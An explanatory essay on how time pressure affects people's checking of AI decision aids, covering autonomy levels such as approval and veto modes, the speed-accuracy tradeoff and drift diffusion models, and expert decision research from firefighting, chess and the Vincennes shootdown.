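# How time pressure should govern how much autonomy AI decision aids receive

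## Time pressure, verification and levels of autonomy

A decision aid is a computer system that recommends, ranks or carries out decisions for which a person is otherwise responsible. Doctors, pilots, reactor operators, programmers and soldiers use such aids, and their employers often expect them to check the output before acting on it. When deadlines shorten or cases pile up, people have less time to check, and somebody has to decide whether to give the aid less autonomy than usual, the same amount, or more.

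A pathologist may have to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells, because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. An AI system may already have displayed an estimate and marked the cells it has classified. With a minute, the pathologist can zoom in and check whether the marked cells really are tumour cells, but in ten seconds they can do little more than notice an absurd estimate. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, put 28 pathology experts in roughly this position, with a ten-second countdown on half of the images and no limit on the rest.

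The pathologist uses that minute for verification, which is a person's check of whether the aid's output is right before it takes effect. A check's catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations it stops, and its false-rejection rate is the share of right recommendations it stops. Both matter, because a pathologist who rejected every AI estimate would have a perfect catch rate but would get no benefit from the AI. The opposite failure is overreliance, which means accepting the aid's advice when it is wrong.

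### When a deadline becomes pressure

Time available is how long a person has before a decision loses its value or events determine the outcome. Time required is how long the person needs to reach a decision of a stated quality. Time pressure occurs when the time required approaches or exceeds the time available.

The words "of a stated quality" matter because a more accurate check can take longer. Counting tumour cells one by one is more accurate than judging by eye, as Rosbach and colleagues note, but it is too slow for routine use, so pathologists judge by eye. Ten seconds may be enough for a glance but is far too short for a count.

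Nuclear safety analysts have had to define these notions exactly because they estimate how often reactor crews fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (2022) defines time available as the period from when the crew acknowledges the alarm or other cue that calls for action until acting would no longer help. Time required is the time to think plus the time to act, which includes walking to the equipment and putting on protective clothing. If core damage would come 60 minutes after a reactor shuts down and the cue appears at minute 40, the crew has 20 minutes available.

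Time required and time available both vary. Most crews take about the same time, but a few take far longer, so the NRC recommends a skewed (lognormal) distribution for time required. The chance of running out of time is the chance that time required exceeds time available. If the median crew in the example needs 10 minutes, and about two thirds of crews need between 6 and 16.5, then roughly one crew in twelve will miss the 20-minute limit, even though the typical crew has twice the time it needs.

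The NRC separates the risk of running out of time from the risk that a crew with enough time makes a mistake anyway. If Pt is the chance of running out of time and Pc the chance of a mistake given enough time, the overall chance of failure is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt). The feeling of being rushed counts toward Pc. The NRC reserves the term "time pressure" for that feeling and warns that it may not match the real situation. A crew can feel rushed with an hour to spare, or feel fine when time is about to run out. How people judge their situation matters too. According to research reviewed in *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), acute stress can sharpen emergency medics who judge their resources sufficient and tends to impair those who don't.

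Hendy, Liao and Milgram (1997), in *Combining time and intensity effects in assessing operator information-processing load*, measured objective time pressure as the ratio of the time a person needs to the time the situation allows. In their model, which they tested on a simulated air traffic control task, that ratio determines both how loaded people feel and how well they perform. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists two alternatives: the plain difference between the two times, and the shortfall divided by the time required. The second alternative gave the best fit in a study of 197 people. It equals one minus time available over time required, so it always ranks cases in the same order as the ratio. The plain difference can rank them differently, because it treats a five-second shortfall the same on a ten-second task, where it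 is crippling, as on a ten-minute one, where it is trivial.

The same person can therefore be pressed for time in one case and not in the next. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) gave 109 medical students and clinicians 16 clinical questions, with three, six or nine minutes to search the literature for each answer. Every participant worked under all three limits. Such questions had taken an average of 6.1 minutes in earlier work, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so the researchers expected people to be pressed for time on 84% of questions with the three-minute limit, half with the six-minute limit and 16% with the nine-minute limit.

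How much pressure a time limit creates depends on the person as well as the question. In *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, Coury and Boulette (1992) allowed for this by setting limits at 100%, 50% and 25% of each participant's own mean time. A hospital that gives everyone ten seconds therefore puts more pressure on some people than on others.

### Where the pressure comes from

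Sometimes a single case has a deadline that extra staff could not extend. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a book chapter on shifting control between people and machines, describes an engine failing during takeoff. Because the runway is limited, the pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what it means, decide whether to abort and begin to slow the aircraft.

Rosbach and colleagues point out that the pressure in real pathology departments comes from the number of specimens, not from a countdown on any one of them. A busy day raises the decision tempo, the rate at which decisions fall due. *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (2016) also measures workload by this rate, as decision requests per unit of time, but acknowledges that complexity, risk and poor data add to the load.

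A surge is a period in which cases arrive faster than reviewers can check them at their normal pace. A reviewer who needs two minutes per case can check 30 an hour. If 40 arrive an hour, either the backlog grows by ten cases an hour or the reviewer cuts the average check to 90 seconds.

The reviewer can at least choose which cases to spend less time on, whereas a pilot on the runway has no easier case to take time from. Researchers can reproduce the reviewer's situation in the laboratory by setting one time limit for a whole set of tasks instead of the usual limit for each task. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes an experiment of this kind by Gabaix and colleagues, in which people spent more time on the harder tasks.

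An attacker can also create time pressure by choosing when to fire and how many missiles to send at once, so a ship's crew may have to deal with many missiles in little time. Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, has several modes for such conditions. Inagaki writes that in one mode an operator still has to press the fire button, while in another the ship defends itself without human intervention because the crew may not be able to respond in time.

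These situations call for different remedies. Adding reviewers, or letting them postpone some cases until the next day, can clear a backlog, but neither helps when an engine fails at takeoff. Time gained against an opponent may last only until the opponent speeds up.

### Ten levels, and what silence means

An aid's level of autonomy is how much it may do without a person, from offering options to acting without being asked. The engineers Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-step scale in 1978. The table paraphrases Sheridan's simplified 1992 version, which Inagaki reproduces, and adds a column showing what happens if the person does not respond.

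| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5: approval mode | Carries out its suggestion once the person says yes | Nothing happens |
| 6: veto mode | Allows a fixed time for a no, then acts | The computer acts |
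| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The computer acts |

According to Inagaki, the human keeps final authority up to level 5 but is no longer assured of it from level 6 on. This matches the division in the last column.

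When the person has time to check every recommendation, approval mode and veto mode work in nearly the same way, because the person accepts or rejects each one and the aid follows that decision. If the person does not finish a check, the aid takes no action in approval mode but goes ahead in veto mode, where the lack of a response is treated as consent.

Suppose, for illustration, that a completed check catches 80% of wrong recommendations and mistakenly rejects 10% of right ones. If the person always finishes in time, both modes carry out 20% of the wrong recommendations and 90% of the right ones. If the same person finishes only half the time, approval mode carries out 10% of the wrong recommendations and 45% of the right ones. Veto mode carries out 60% of the wrong ones and 95% of the right ones. Which outcome is better depends on how harmful it is to take a wrong action compared with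 failing to take a right one.

(This assumes that people who have not finished checking withhold their yes. Someone with a hundred cases waiting may just click, and then approval mode protects nobody.)

A simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki, which Inagaki summarises, compared levels 5, 6 and 7. The task, shutting off the coolant flow at a particular pipe, came from the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. Level 6 had the shortest average completion time, and level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. Acting without waiting for approval therefore saved time and effort. Those are not the only considerations, though, because an aid in veto mode also carries out any action that nobody stops in time.

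### Four functions that can have different levels

A single number for a whole system's level of autonomy leaves out differences between its functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can set the level of autonomy separately for each.

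In air traffic control, the level of autonomy differs by function. Inagaki reports the conclusions of a US National Research Council committee that debated what new civil systems should automate. The committee concluded that information gathering and analysis should be highly automated, as they largely were already through radar, weather and schedule systems. Human controllers should continue to make the decisions, with automation limited to certain decision aids then in development. Pilots carry out those decisions and delegate most of the work to autopilots and flight management systems.

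A machine with high autonomy in gathering information can also withhold some of it. Inagaki notes that if an engine catches fire late in the takeoff run, an airliner's warning system may hold back the fire bell until the aircraft reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until a set time has passed, such as 25 seconds. The designers judged in advance that pilots should not have to deal with the bell at that moment, and the pilots cannot verify information that has not reached them.

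### Three answers to rising tempo

One answer to rising time pressure is to give the aid less autonomy. People check poorly when hurried, so an aid that normally acts unless someone objects should wait for approval, and an aid that normally waits for approval should only make suggestions. This fits human-centred automation, the engineering principle that the human operator must remain the final authority.

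Time pressure can also be a reason to give the aid more autonomy. If no person can finish a check in time, requiring one means acting late or not at all. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse, who argued in 1988 that people have little attention to spare for an aid just when they need it most, so the aid may have to intervene without being asked.

Another option is to divide the work differently between person and machine without changing the level of autonomy for the whole job. The machine might take over the routine parts so that the person can concentrate on the most important ones, or it might take a safe holding action, a small, reversible step that limits harm until a human makes the real decision.

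## Why accuracy falls when people have less time

People tend to make more mistakes when they decide faster, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy tradeoff. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews evidence for it in humans, monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants. The tradeoff also applies to checking an aid's advice, because the person gathers evidence and then decides whether to accept the advice. How much accuracy falls when the check is shorter depends on what the person would have done with the extra time.

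### Measuring the tradeoff

The simplest way to hurry people in an experiment is to tell them to be fast. Heitz notes that instructions have large effects, but that people interpret them differently and tend to drift back to their natural pace. A deadline is more exact, because anyone who answers late hears a buzzer or loses the reward. But people know the deadline in advance, so they can settle for less evidence from the start. Response signals prevent this by making people answer when a cue arrives at a time they can't predict. The cue interrupts a decision that began in the ordinary way, so accuracy shows how much the person had worked out by that moment.

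In *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014), ten people watched a cloud of moving dots, 16% of which drifted together to the left or right. They earned about a cent each time they correctly reported the direction. In the first sessions they could take as long as they liked. Later they had 800 or 1,000 milliseconds, and a late answer earned nothing. Among answers given within 800 milliseconds, accuracy fell from 96% in the untimed sessions to 90% with the 800-millisecond deadline, and mean response time fell from 602 to 519 milliseconds.

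Some of that speed probably came from practice. In untimed blocks during the later sessions, the same people averaged 548 milliseconds and were right 94% of the time. Compared with those blocks, the deadline lowered accuracy by four percentage points and shortened responses by about 30 milliseconds. The time difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

People also differ in how quickly their accuracy improves as they get more time. Heitz describes an experiment in which he and Engle asked people to identify a letter surrounded by distracting letters, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. When the distractors conflicted with the target, people with high and low working memory capacity both performed near chance at the fastest speeds and reached about the same accuracy given enough time. In between, the high-capacity group improved faster,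 a difference that an untimed test would not have shown.

People guess when a deadline is short enough, but guessing can't explain the whole tradeoff between speed and accuracy. One early theory held that hurried people guess more often and otherwise decide as well as ever, which would mean that a rushed reviewer does some checks properly and the rest not at all. But when the psychologist Swensson set aside the answers that looked like guesses, accuracy on a hard task still varied with response time. Reed used response signals to prevent fast guesses, and accuracy still varied with time.

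### Evidence builds up to a threshold

Most researchers now explain the tradeoff with models in which a person accumulates evidence until there is enough to decide. The drift diffusion model is a widely used example. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) explains it for readers without much mathematics.

Suppose a person is checking whether a recommendation is right. Each moment of looking yields a little evidence, some of it misleading, and the person keeps a running total that starts at zero. On average the total moves towards the correct answer at a rate v, called the drift, while random noise of size s pushes it up and down. The person answers when the total first reaches a threshold, correctly at +A and wrongly at −A. A higher A means a more cautious decision.

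Waiting helps because the noise partly cancels out. We can ignore the thresholds for now and set v = s = 1, with time in seconds. After a quarter of a second, the total averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it points to the wrong answer 31% of the time. After four seconds, it averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2 and points to the wrong answer about 2% of the time.

With the thresholds back in place, the chance of a mistake and the average time to decide are:

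error = 1 / (1 + exp(2Av/s²))

mean decision time = (A/v) tanh(Av/s²)

Both follow from the more general formulas in Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*. (The time a person takes to perceive the case and press a button comes on top, typically 0.1 to 0.5 seconds according to Myers and colleagues.)

With v = s = 1, a threshold of 2 gives an error rate of 1.8% and a mean decision time of 1.93 seconds. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises the error rate to 11.9% and cuts the mean time to 0.76 seconds. At 0.5, the error rate is 26.9% and the mean time is 0.23 seconds.

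Early evidence improves accuracy the most. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 takes about half a second more and removes 15 percentage points of error, while raising it from 1 to 2 takes more than twice as much extra time and removes 10. Even a very short check can therefore help. But a person who lowers the threshold from 2 to 1 to save 1.2 seconds makes more than six times as many mistakes, which matters a great deal if each one has serious consequences.

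### When the less accurate decision is better

When other cases are waiting or the situation is getting worse, a fast decision with more errors can be better than a slow one with fewer.

The reward rate is a common measure of this. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) defines it as the probability of being right divided by the average time per decision, including the gap before the next case. The table gives correct decisions per minute for the same three thresholds, again with v = s = 1.

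| Threshold | 1 second between cases | 5 seconds between cases | 20 seconds between cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.1 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 35.6 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

When the next case comes after one second, the decider who rushes most gets the most cases right. With 20 seconds between cases, the most careful decider does best because rushing gains little.

This calculation treats a mistake as no worse than a missed reward. If each mistake instead cancels out five correct decisions, the threshold of 2 scores higher even with a one-second gap, with a net score of 18 a minute compared with about minus 30 for the threshold of 0.5. A higher decision tempo is therefore a reason to be less careful only if mistakes do little enough harm.

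People adjust to the pace of a task even without instructions or a deadline. In experiments Heitz reports, participants decided faster and less accurately when researchers shortened only the pause between trials. The adjustment could take 20 trials or more, and some people never made it. According to earlier work that Karşılar and colleagues review, people also tend to start out too cautious to maximize their reward and become less cautious with practice. Their initial caution may be sensible, because setting the threshold somewhat too high loses less reward than setting it too low by the same amount.

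Trying to be accurate can leave people worse off when delay reduces the payoff. In *When time is money* (1996), participants chose between gambles whose value shrank as they deliberated. Under this pressure, those who aimed for accuracy had a lower expected payoff than those who aimed to save effort.

### Lowering the threshold as a deadline approaches

A constant threshold makes sense when a person can take as long as the decision needs. With a deadline, the best threshold falls as time runs out. Frazier and Yu proved this for a large class of deadlines in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*. Their model penalizes a wrong answer by 1, each unit of time by c, and a missed deadline by d, which is at least 0.5.

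We can work out when the person should answer by reasoning backwards from the deadline. At the last possible moment, they should answer whatever the evidence, because even a coin-flip has an average penalty of only 0.5 and the penalty for lateness is at least that large. One step earlier, it is worth waiting only if one more piece of evidence could plausibly change the answer, which requires the evidence so far to be almost evenly balanced. Further back, new evidence has more time to matter, so the person should require stronger evidence before answering. The thresholds for the two answers therefore start far apart and move closer until they meet. If the person isn't sure when the deadline will come, the thresholds should move closer earlier.

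The condition on d matters for decision aids. If missing the deadline does less harm than guessing would, an undecided person may do better to let it pass, and Frazier and Yu note that the thresholds may then move apart over time instead. This can happen in approval mode. When an unanswered recommendation lapses and little harm results, a reviewer has no reason to approve it on weak evidence just because time is nearly up.

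Karşılar and colleagues used their dots experiment to test whether people follow the optimal rule. Wrong answers and late answers both earned nothing, so a participant who was still unsure at 790 milliseconds should have guessed, and accuracy should have fallen towards 50% near the deadline. But in the last 50 milliseconds before the 800-millisecond deadline, the nine participants with enough answers to analyse were still right 78% of the time on average, and none was below 63%. People with a poorer sense of time should also have started relaxing their standards earlier, but the researchers found no sign that they did.

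The participants became less cautious overall, but much more slowly within each decision than the theory recommends. A threshold that stays the same throughout each decision can produce the mild decline they showed. Karşılar and colleagues suggest that people may regard errors as worse than missed answers, or that less than a second is too short to adjust a threshold midway. Participants missed only 1.7% of the short deadlines, so waiting for more evidence rarely made them too late to answer.

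### Advice as a head start

In the model so far, the person starts with no preference between accepting and rejecting. But someone who sees the aid's recommendation first may begin the check already leaning towards it. The simplest way to represent this is to start the running total slightly closer to the aid's answer. Myers and colleagues describe the starting point as a bias towards one response.

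Let x₀ be the starting point, positive if it favours the correct answer and negative if it favours the wrong one. The formula from Srivastava and colleagues becomes:

error = [exp(−2x₀v/s²) − exp(−2Av/s²)] / [exp(2Av/s²) − exp(−2Av/s²)]

Give the aid a head start of 0.2. When the aid is wrong, x₀ = −0.2 and the error is to accept its advice. When the aid is right, x₀ = +0.2 and the error is to reject it. With v = s = 1 as before:

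| Threshold | Wrong advice accepted, no head start | Wrong advice accepted, with head start | Right advice rejected, with head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 18.7% | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 47.8% | 12.9% |

An initial lean toward accepting the recommendation hardly matters for a careful person, because it is only a tenth of the distance to the threshold and there is plenty of time for evidence to overturn it. The same lean is two fifths of the distance for a hurried person, who catches 52% of wrong recommendations instead of 97% and rejects 13% of correct ones instead of about 1%.

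Leaning towards the aid can still be sensible. By the formula, a head start of 0.2 reduces total errors whenever the aid is right more than about 60% of the time, whatever the threshold. If the aid is right 80% of the time, the person with a threshold of 0.5 would err in 19.9% of cases instead of 26.9%. But the remaining errors are concentrated in the cases where the aid is wrong, which are the ones the check is meant to catch.

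A better aid makes this more extreme. Someone who believes an aid is right 90% of the time, and who minds both kinds of error equally, should give it a head start of 1.1. That is already past a threshold of 1 or 0.5, so a hurried person should accept the aid's answer without looking. They would then be wrong 10% of the time, compared with 26.9% if they decided alone in 0.23 seconds. But they would no longer be checking the aid's answer, so requiring their signature would only add delay.

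All of these numbers are illustrative. The head start of 0.2 doesn't come from an experiment, and advice may influence people in other ways. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* fitted a related model to people's decisions to agree or disagree with advice. In its second experiment, the best-fitting version let both the distance to the threshold and the speed at which evidence built up vary, and that speed was the same for AI and human advice. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* describes another such model, which Strickland and colleagues built to study the effects of aids that warn of conflicts between aircraft. If advice changes how people take in the evidence as well as where they start, a longer check will correct less of its influence than the table implies.

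### Slower decisions

Most of these experiments use decisions that last about a second, whereas checking a diagnosis or a piece of code may take minutes. Even in fast tasks, hurry can affect more than the threshold. *The time-course of distractor-based activation modulates effects of speed-accuracy tradeoffs* cites evidence that it also affects how quickly people accumulate evidence and how long they take to move. In *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset*, Teichert, Ferrera and Grinband (2014) had people judge the motion of faint dots among more conspicuous ones. When the instructions stressed accuracy, participants raised their threshold and waited slightly before weighing the evidence, which gave them time to focus on the right dots. A person in a hurry may start too soon and gather evidence from whatever stands out most.

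The tradeoff between speed and accuracy also appears in slower work. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants gathered information over a series of steps to pick out one ship. Those who took more steps were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.47, though this compares different people and may partly reflect how diligent they were. An automated aid cut the average number of steps from 20 to 16 while accuracy rose. A good aid can therefore let people be both faster and more accurate, at least when results are averaged across right and wrong advice.

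*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) reports a classic set of studies on what people do when they don't have time for a longer decision. Students chose among four gambles, each with four possible payoffs. The payoffs and their probabilities were hidden behind boxes on a screen. A box opened only while the mouse pointer was on it, so the researchers could see what each student looked at, in what order and for how long.

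Sixteen students chose among gambles, sometimes with no time limit and sometimes with a limit of 15 seconds. Under the limit, they spent 0.49 seconds on each item instead of 0.67. They also filtered the information, opening 17 boxes instead of 35 and giving a larger share of their time to the most probable outcome. They may also have changed strategy, shifting somewhat from working through one gamble at a time to comparing all the gambles on a single outcome, although this difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

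Ten other students had 25 seconds. They also sped up, but the evidence that they filtered was weaker, and they didn't change strategy. Payne and colleagues concluded that people under time pressure may first work faster, then look at less information, and change how they decide only if that isn't enough. Two small groups of students are weak evidence for a general sequence, but it is plausible. If it holds, a moderate deadline and a severe one can produce different kinds of mistakes.

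Switching to a simpler strategy can improve accuracy when time is short. Payne and colleagues also simulated ten decision rules on a computer, limiting the number of mental operations to represent limited time. They scored each rule from 0, for choosing at random, to 1, for a full weighing of every option on every attribute. With a limit of 50 operations, the full weighing often stopped before it had considered every option, and in one set of conditions its score fell to 0.2. A cruder rule, elimination by aspects, checks every option on the most important attribute, discards those that fall below a cutoff, and repeats the process with the next attribute. Its average score fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, and it was the most accurate rule in three of the four environments they tested under the tightest limit.

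The students seem to have learned something similar. With 15 seconds they chose worse than without a limit, but nearly all of the loss came in the first half of the session. By the second half, their choices under the deadline were about as good as their untimed ones. Practice under realistic time limits may therefore recover accuracy that a first encounter with the deadline would make look lost for good. (Experienced people may not compare options at all, if they recognise the situation.)

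When someone checks an aid's advice, lowering their threshold for accepting it and skipping a step cause different patterns of error. Suppose a pharmacist checks a recommended dose by recalculating it from the patient's weight, then looking up kidney function, then looking for drug interactions. If they do each step a little less carefully, they will miss somewhat more errors of every kind. If they skip the kidney results, they will catch as many arithmetic mistakes as before but none of the doses that are dangerous only because the patient's kidneys are failing. Their overall catch rate might look respectable in both cases, but in the second they would keep missing those doses however many cases they checked.

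## How experts decide when time is short

The students in Payne and colleagues' experiments compared gambles they had never seen before, but an experienced fire commander has seen hundreds of burning houses and may not compare options at all. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 US fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about incidents that had tested them. In 32 incidents, they identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something different.

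The officers compared two or more options at only 18 of the 156 decision points, just under 12%. At 127 of them, or 81%, they recognised a familiar type of situation and did what they would normally do. At the other 11 they had to work out a new response. By their own estimates, 78% of the decisions took less than a minute, and they generally didn't think of them as decisions.

Eight of the 18 comparisons came from one fire at an oil pumping station. It burned for almost a week, and the local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it, so they often conferred for hours before acting. In all the other incidents, officers compared options at 10 of 134 decision points. Experts may well compare options when they have time and don't know from experience what to do.

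These percentages are rough. The officers were working from memory, in some cases of fires more than five years old, and the researchers inferred much of the coding without measuring whether independent coders would agree. They also counted a moment as a decision point even if the only alternative was something a foolish novice might consider, which experts would not be expected to consider. On the other hand, the interviewers looked for deliberate comparison first and turned to other explanations only when they couldn't find it. A larger limitation for anyone designing a check is that Klein and colleagues didn't measure how often the officers' decisions were right.

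### Recognition-primed decisions

Klein and colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. A commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke and the materials of the building, and recognises a type of situation. This recognition gives the commander sensible goals, expectations about what will happen next, and a typical action. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action and does it if it seems to work. If they see a problem, they adjust the action, and if they can't fix it, they move on to the next one that comes to mind.

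Commanders can find out that they have misread a scene when these expectations are not met. At a fire in a plastics factory, one officer aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. If he was hitting the heart of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) treats this kind of diagnosis as a separate level of the model, between simply matching a situation to a typical one and mentally testing an action.

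Another commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman dangling from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined his crew turning her over and saw that this would endanger everyone. A second kind of strap had the same problem, and he couldn't think of a simple way to adapt it. Then he thought of the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. These belts fasten easily from behind. He had considered four options, one after another, in less than a minute.

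The woman was too slim for the belt and slipped through it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he could simply have tied a rope to her wrists, but this hadn't occurred to him because firefighters no longer thought of ropes as a main rescue tool. As this case shows, a commander who takes the first workable option always has something ready to do, but may never think of a better option.

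### Watching commanders instead of asking them

People can misremember how they made a decision, so evidence from the incidents themselves is useful. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) put cameras on the helmets of UK incident commanders and recorded 33 incidents, from minor ones to major road accidents. They coded the commanders' activity as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. Official guidance told commanders to assess, then plan, then act. In practice, commanders were significantly more likely to go straight from assessing to acting, even at the start of an incident, when planning should have been most common.

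This fits the recognition-primed model, but a camera can't record a silent plan. A follow-up paper, *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes* (Cohen-Hatton and Honey, 2015), acknowledges that commanders may plan without showing it. Cohen-Hatton and Honey still wanted commanders to make their plans explicit, because a crew can't share a plan that exists only in the commander's head.

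The training took an hour and taught commanders to ask three questions before acting: why am I doing this, what do I expect to happen, and are the benefits worth the risks? In virtual reality, 46 commanders dealt with a house fire, a road accident and a fire in a skip. Those with standard training again tended to go straight from assessing to acting, while those who had learned the questions were more likely to form a plan first. They also anticipated how the incident might develop more than twice as often. They responded to unexpected events in an average of 4.5 seconds, compared with 5.7 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

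Ten more commanders then faced the same scenarios with real crews and equipment. The training again made them plan more, with no sign that it slowed them down, although a modest delay could easily go undetected in a group of ten. Cohen-Hatton and Honey didn't test whether the extra planning led to better decisions. UK fire services adopted the technique anyway, and according to Cardiff University's *Improving decision-making in the emergency services*, it is now part of national guidance for incident commanders and of the joint doctrine for all the emergency services. In its guidance, the National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC) accepts that the first commander at a life-threatening incident will probably decide by intuition, and includes a rapid mental check of the plan before the commander acts on it.

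Someone checking an aid may be able to ask a short set of fixed questions even when there is no time to compare the options fully.

### Chess players with less time

Chess lets researchers measure the quality of experts' quick decisions, because a computer can evaluate every move. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) analyses more than 80,000 moves from nearly 1,600 professional games. Each player had at least two hours per game and could choose how to divide that time among moves. The study excludes the first fifteen moves, which professionals often memorise, and compares the rest with the choices of a chess engine far stronger than any human.

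Moves that players made faster were better on average, even after the researchers allowed for how complex the position was and how clearly the best move stood out. This doesn't mean that rushing helps. Players choose when to stop thinking, and they can stop early when they see a clearly good move, whereas a long think may mean that they haven't found one. Among moves that took the same time, quality was lower when the player had less time left on the clock. A supervisor who treats every quick approval of an aid's advice as careless will therefore wrongly suspect some people who recognised the case at once. (A supervisor who treats it as a sign of mastery will be fooled by people who just click.)

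Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, found that the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well as time limits got tighter, both in games on an online server and in world championship matches. They concluded that slow processes, such as searching through possible continuations, are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. If expertise consisted mainly of fast recognition, time pressure should have hurt strong players less than weak ones.

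The effect of time pressure also depends on how much time is left. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* describes a study in which time pressure had practically no effect on error rates until players had less than ten seconds for a move. The position's difficulty mattered much more. One extra blunder among five available moves raised the error rate about as much as having a chess rating 600 points lower, which is roughly the gap between the best players in history and a serious amateur.

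The chess results change how we should read the fireground study. Experts get a good first idea by recognizing the situation, then test it more slowly by imagining the consequences. When time is very short, they still have the first idea but may not be able to test it. They may therefore be less reliable without feeling any less sure.

### When to trust a quick judgement

Gary Klein, who led the fireground study, admired expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. When they tried to work out where they disagreed, they found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein argue that we should trust an expert's quick judgement only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the expert has had the chance to learn those cues through practice with good feedback.

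Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but careful interviews uncovered the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock pickers fail the first condition and have nothing to learn from years of practice, because if public information could reliably predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

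People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he infected them. A person who checks an aid's advice can have a milder version of this problem. If a bank employee rejects every loan the aid flags as risky, nobody finds out which of those applicants would have repaid, and the employee can keep believing the aid is always right.

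People can't tell by introspection whether they have met the two conditions. Kahneman and Klein argue that a correct intuition and a baseless one feel the same, and that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, even if the information is poor. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman felt sure he could predict which candidates would make good officers, and he still felt sure after results from officer school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

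An organisation also can't rely on job titles to choose who checks an AI aid. Professionals are often skilled at one part of their work and not at another. For example, auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) notes that rank and years of service are not always closely related to performance either, so the most senior person may not check an aid well.

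### Seeing the wrong situation

An expert who misreads a scene can quickly and confidently make the wrong decision. Klein reviewed 25 poor decisions and found that lack of experience was by far the most common cause. Fewer resulted from information arriving too late. In a third group, the decision makers had the information they needed but explained away each clue that contradicted their view of the situation, with explanations that may each have been plausible on their own.

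One commander in the fireground study revised his judgement of a fire more than once, each time after another look at the building. He was called to an apartment building with a suspected basement fire, expected burning rubbish, and saw no smoke at the front. In the basement he found flames climbing the laundry chute. He still thought his crew could contain them and sent a hose to the second floor, but the fire had already passed the third. When he went back outside and saw smoke coming from the eaves, he called for more crews and switched from putting out the fire to getting people out.

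In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner after the crew mistook it for a hostile military aircraft and nobody corrected the error in time. Kahneman and Klein call this a catastrophic failure of expert decision making, and point out that the ship carried some of the Navy's most advanced technology. Good sensors and displays don't prevent a disaster if the people using them misunderstand what they are looking at.

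The Navy responded with a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). In 1989, thirty researchers who studied firefighters, reactor controllers, military officers and others met to look for patterns common to how these people decide. Their field became known as naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people make real decisions under difficult conditions.

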